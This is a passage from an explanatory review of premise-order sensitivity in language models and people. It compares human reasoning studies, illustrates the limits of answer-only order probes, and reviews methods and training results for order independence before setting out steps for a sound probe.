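Scores fell most on the two tasks where the models did worst in either order. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' long prompts, but the models may also have been less certain of their answers, and small influences change uncertain answers more easily. One of their examples of the dangers of order sensitivity, the steps for assembling machinery, fits their argument poorly because the order of the steps is part of the content.

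The main objection to their claim is that premise order also affects people, who can reason. *The effect of premise order in conditional reasoning* (Girotto, Tasso and colleagues, 1997) examines arguments such as "If the shop is open, the light is on. The light is not on. Therefore the shop is not open." People find this form, called modus tollens, harder than modus ponens, which goes from "The shop is open" to "The light is on".

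Girotto and colleagues found that people did better on modus tollens when the fact about the light came before the rule. They had predicted this from the theory that people reason by imagining possible situations. Someone who hears the rule first imagines an open shop with its light on, and may not think of a shop with its light off. Hearing first that the light is off brings that situation to mind. The order made no difference with rules such as "The shop is open only if the light is on". On this theory, such rules bring the unlit shop to mind from the start. The order also did not significantly affect how often people committed fallacies.

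Chen and colleagues cite a study to show that order matters little to people, but the study also contains a clear order effect on a simple inference.

Order affects people's reasoning about space too. They make more errors, and take longer to read the premises, when the premises jump from one pair of objects to an unconnected pair. The comparisons "Priya is taller than Quinn. Nina is taller than Omar. Omar is taller than Priya" have this structure, since the first two share no names. *The mental model theory of spatial reasoning re-examined* reports that when one premise left the arrangement of the objects open, people found the problem easier if that premise came last rather than first.

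Chen and colleagues also cite a 2000 study by Dekeyser and colleagues as evidence that people prefer premises in the order of the proof. They suggest that this order lets a reader draw each conclusion while reading, without going back to look for the next premise.

These results fit the distinction between competence and performance. Someone may know how to multiply three-digit numbers (competence) but make mistakes doing it in their head (performance). If an order effect is a failure of performance, it should shrink when the problem gets shorter or the reasoner gets more room to work.

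Some order effects in language models do depend on the difficulty of the task. GPT-4-turbo's order effect almost vanished on short proofs, and GPT-5.4's answers became more stable when it reasoned for longer, at least on lines of up to 1,024 people. But difficulty is a poor explanation for why Phi-3-mini chose A in every version of the radiator question, which requires only one familiar fact.

The argument from logic therefore supports the claim that when reordering a prompt changes a particular answer more often than chance would, the content alone can't explain the change. It also sets a standard that a reliable reasoner should meet. The human results count against the stronger claim that a system with order effects cannot reason at all, since people show order effects too.

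The human results don't show that order effects in models have the same causes as those in people. They also don't show whether models are more sensitive to order than people are, because Chen and colleagues gave their 12-rule problems only to models. Giving people the same problems on paper, in the same orders, would allow a direct comparison.

### What does the absence of an effect show?

Two programs can give the same answers under every ordering and still work differently. Suppose a problem has the rules "dune leads to kiln", "kiln leads to moss" and "moss leads to reed", and the task is to find where a chain starting at dune ends.

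The first program, the sorter, puts the rules in alphabetical order and then looks up each one it needs. The second, the searcher, leaves the list as it is and, at each step, reads from the top until it finds the rule that begins with the current word.

| Rules as listed | Sorter's list | Places where the searcher finds each rule | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| kiln → moss, dune → kiln, moss → reed | dune → kiln, kiln → moss, moss → reed | 2, 1, 3 | Reed |
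| moss → reed, kiln → moss, dune → kiln | dune → kiln, kiln → moss, moss → reed | 3, 2, 1 | Reed |
| dune → kiln, moss → reed, kiln → moss | dune → kiln, kiln → moss, moss → reed | 1, 3, 2 | Reed |

Once the sorter has sorted the list, its internal state is the same for every ordering. The searcher's state varies with the ordering because it has to keep track of different places in each one. Both answer correctly under all six orderings, and they will agree on every other chain of this kind, so no order probe that records only answers can distinguish them, however many problems and orderings it includes.

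Measuring effort might help, but not in this example, because the searcher reads six rules in total under every ordering (2 + 1 + 3 under the first and 3 + 2 + 1 under the second). If the list included irrelevant rules, the total would depend on their positions. The extra reasoning tokens that GPT-5.4 used on reordered and partly reworded problems may be a similar sign of effort.

A model could also answer "reed" every time by using a shortcut, such as naming the only word that never begins a rule. Reordering the rules would never expose this shortcut, but adding the unconnected rule "fern leads to lake" would, because "lake" would be a second word that never begins a rule.

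A researcher has to examine a model's internals to tell whether it is a sorter or a searcher. Tao found that the more accurate models kept different orders of the function rules more distinct internally, as a searcher would, but did not test whether the models used that information.

### Building in order independence

Developers can also make a model's answers independent of order without improving its reasoning. The simplest way is to sort the answer options alphabetically before sending them to the model. Every ordering of the options then produces the same prompt, so apart from run-to-run variation, any model will pass a reordering test, even one that always picks the first option.

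Other methods change how the model processes the prompt. Guan and colleagues describe Set-Based Prompting, a 2024 method by McIlroy-Young and colleagues that changes the positional encoding and the attention mask. Such changes can guarantee that the order of items doesn't affect the output. If interchangeable items share position numbers and can't attend to one another, the model computes the same vectors for each item in every order, and later tokens receive the same collection of vectors. One version of Laya, the model that scores options directly, became almost insensitive to their order in the same way. Guan and colleagues warn that Set-Based Prompting may lower performance, because the model did not see this kind of input in training.

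Training is another approach. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, compared several methods on tasks with the worked examples or retrieved documents in eight random orders. They measured consistency as the share of the eight answers that matched the most common one. The table compares each method with ordinary training on the original examples. The two training methods each have 15 results, from three small models on five datasets. The other two have five each, all from Llama 3.2 3B.

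| Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Training on shuffled copies | Fell in 14 of 15 | Rose in 12 of 15 |
| DGAO, the reinforcement learning method that Chu and colleagues propose | Rose in 15 of 15 | Rose in 14 of 15 |
| PINE, which changes attention and position information | Fell in 5 of 5 | Fell in 5 of 5 |
| Telling the model to ignore order | Changed by less than 0.4 points | Changed by less than 0.3 points |

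Training on shuffled copies often made models more consistently wrong. On one set of mathematics problems, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's consistency from 78.0% to 83.2% but lowered its accuracy from 28.3% to 18.8%. On average, the most common wrong answer made up 64.9% of the eight answers, up from 51.2%.

DGAO did better, but most of its gains were small. Half of the accuracy gains were 0.66 points or less, and the largest was 3.79. Chu and colleagues present it as rewarding correct answers and stable groups of answers separately. Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, g the average of r over the eight orders of the same question, and b the average over all the questions in a training batch. The reward signal, before rescaling, is

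α(g − b) + (1 − α)(r − g).

The first term is meant to encourage stability and the second accuracy, and α sets the balance between them. In the main experiments, α was 0.5, which reduces the formula to

(r − b)/2.

With this setting, the group average g drops out, so a correct answer earned the same reward whether the model got the other seven orders right or wrong. The method therefore rewarded correct answers to shuffled prompts and gave no separate reward for stability. Consistency could still rise, because a model that answers correctly in every order also gives the same answer in every order.

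Chu and colleagues also ran the method on Llama 3.2 3B with α set to 0, which leaves only r − g. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points across the five datasets, nearly as much as the 1.4 points with the full method, but consistency fell on four of them. Most of the accuracy gain therefore did not require greater consistency.

He and colleagues had better results from training on shuffled copies, which in their case were logic problems with reordered premises. The table gives average accuracy on three datasets.

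| Model and training | Original order | Shuffled premises | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original problems only | 62.9% | 61.8% | 1.1 points |
| Llama 3 8B, with shuffled copies | 70.7% | 69.0% | 1.7 points |
| Llama 2 13B, original problems only | 54.9% | 52.9% | 2.0 points |
| Llama 2 13B, with shuffled copies | 63.1% | 62.6% | 0.5 points |

Accuracy rose by seven to ten points in both orders, but the gap between the orders narrowed in only one of the two models. The shuffled copies also doubled the number of training examples while the number of passes stayed at four, so some of the improvement may have come from extra training. Training another model on two identical copies of each problem would show how much. Accuracy and order independence can therefore change separately, and an increase in one is weak evidence of an increase in the other.

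### A procedure for a sound probe

To test whether a model works through if-then rules in the order listed, an investigator can first use a proof program to confirm that every version of the prompt has the same answer.

1. **Write down what each rival rule predicts.** If the model uses only content, it should do equally well in every order. If it follows the list, it should do best when the rules are in proof order. If it relies on whatever it read last, it should do best when the useful rules are close to the question. A comparison on which all the rivals agree can't help to choose between them.

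2. **Cross the factors that might be confused.** Here, the investigator would put the useful rules in proof order or in a shuffled order, and place them near the question or far from it, which gives four conditions. Li and colleagues used the same principle when they put each of ten sets of examples in ten orders.

3. **Choose the shuffled orders at random.** An investigator who instead searches for orders that make the model fail should compare the result with the worst from the same number of repeats of a single order. Random orders also give a stable answer a definite meaning. Tao used 49 of them for each problem. If 6% of all possible orders changed a model's answer, 49 random orders would miss every one of them only about 5% of the time.

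4. **Run every prompt at least twice.** This provides a repeated-run baseline for each order, and only flips in excess of the average baseline are evidence of an order effect.

5. **Report the paired outcomes.** The report should give all four counts for each pair of orders and, if there are more than two possible answers, the number of changes from one wrong answer to another.
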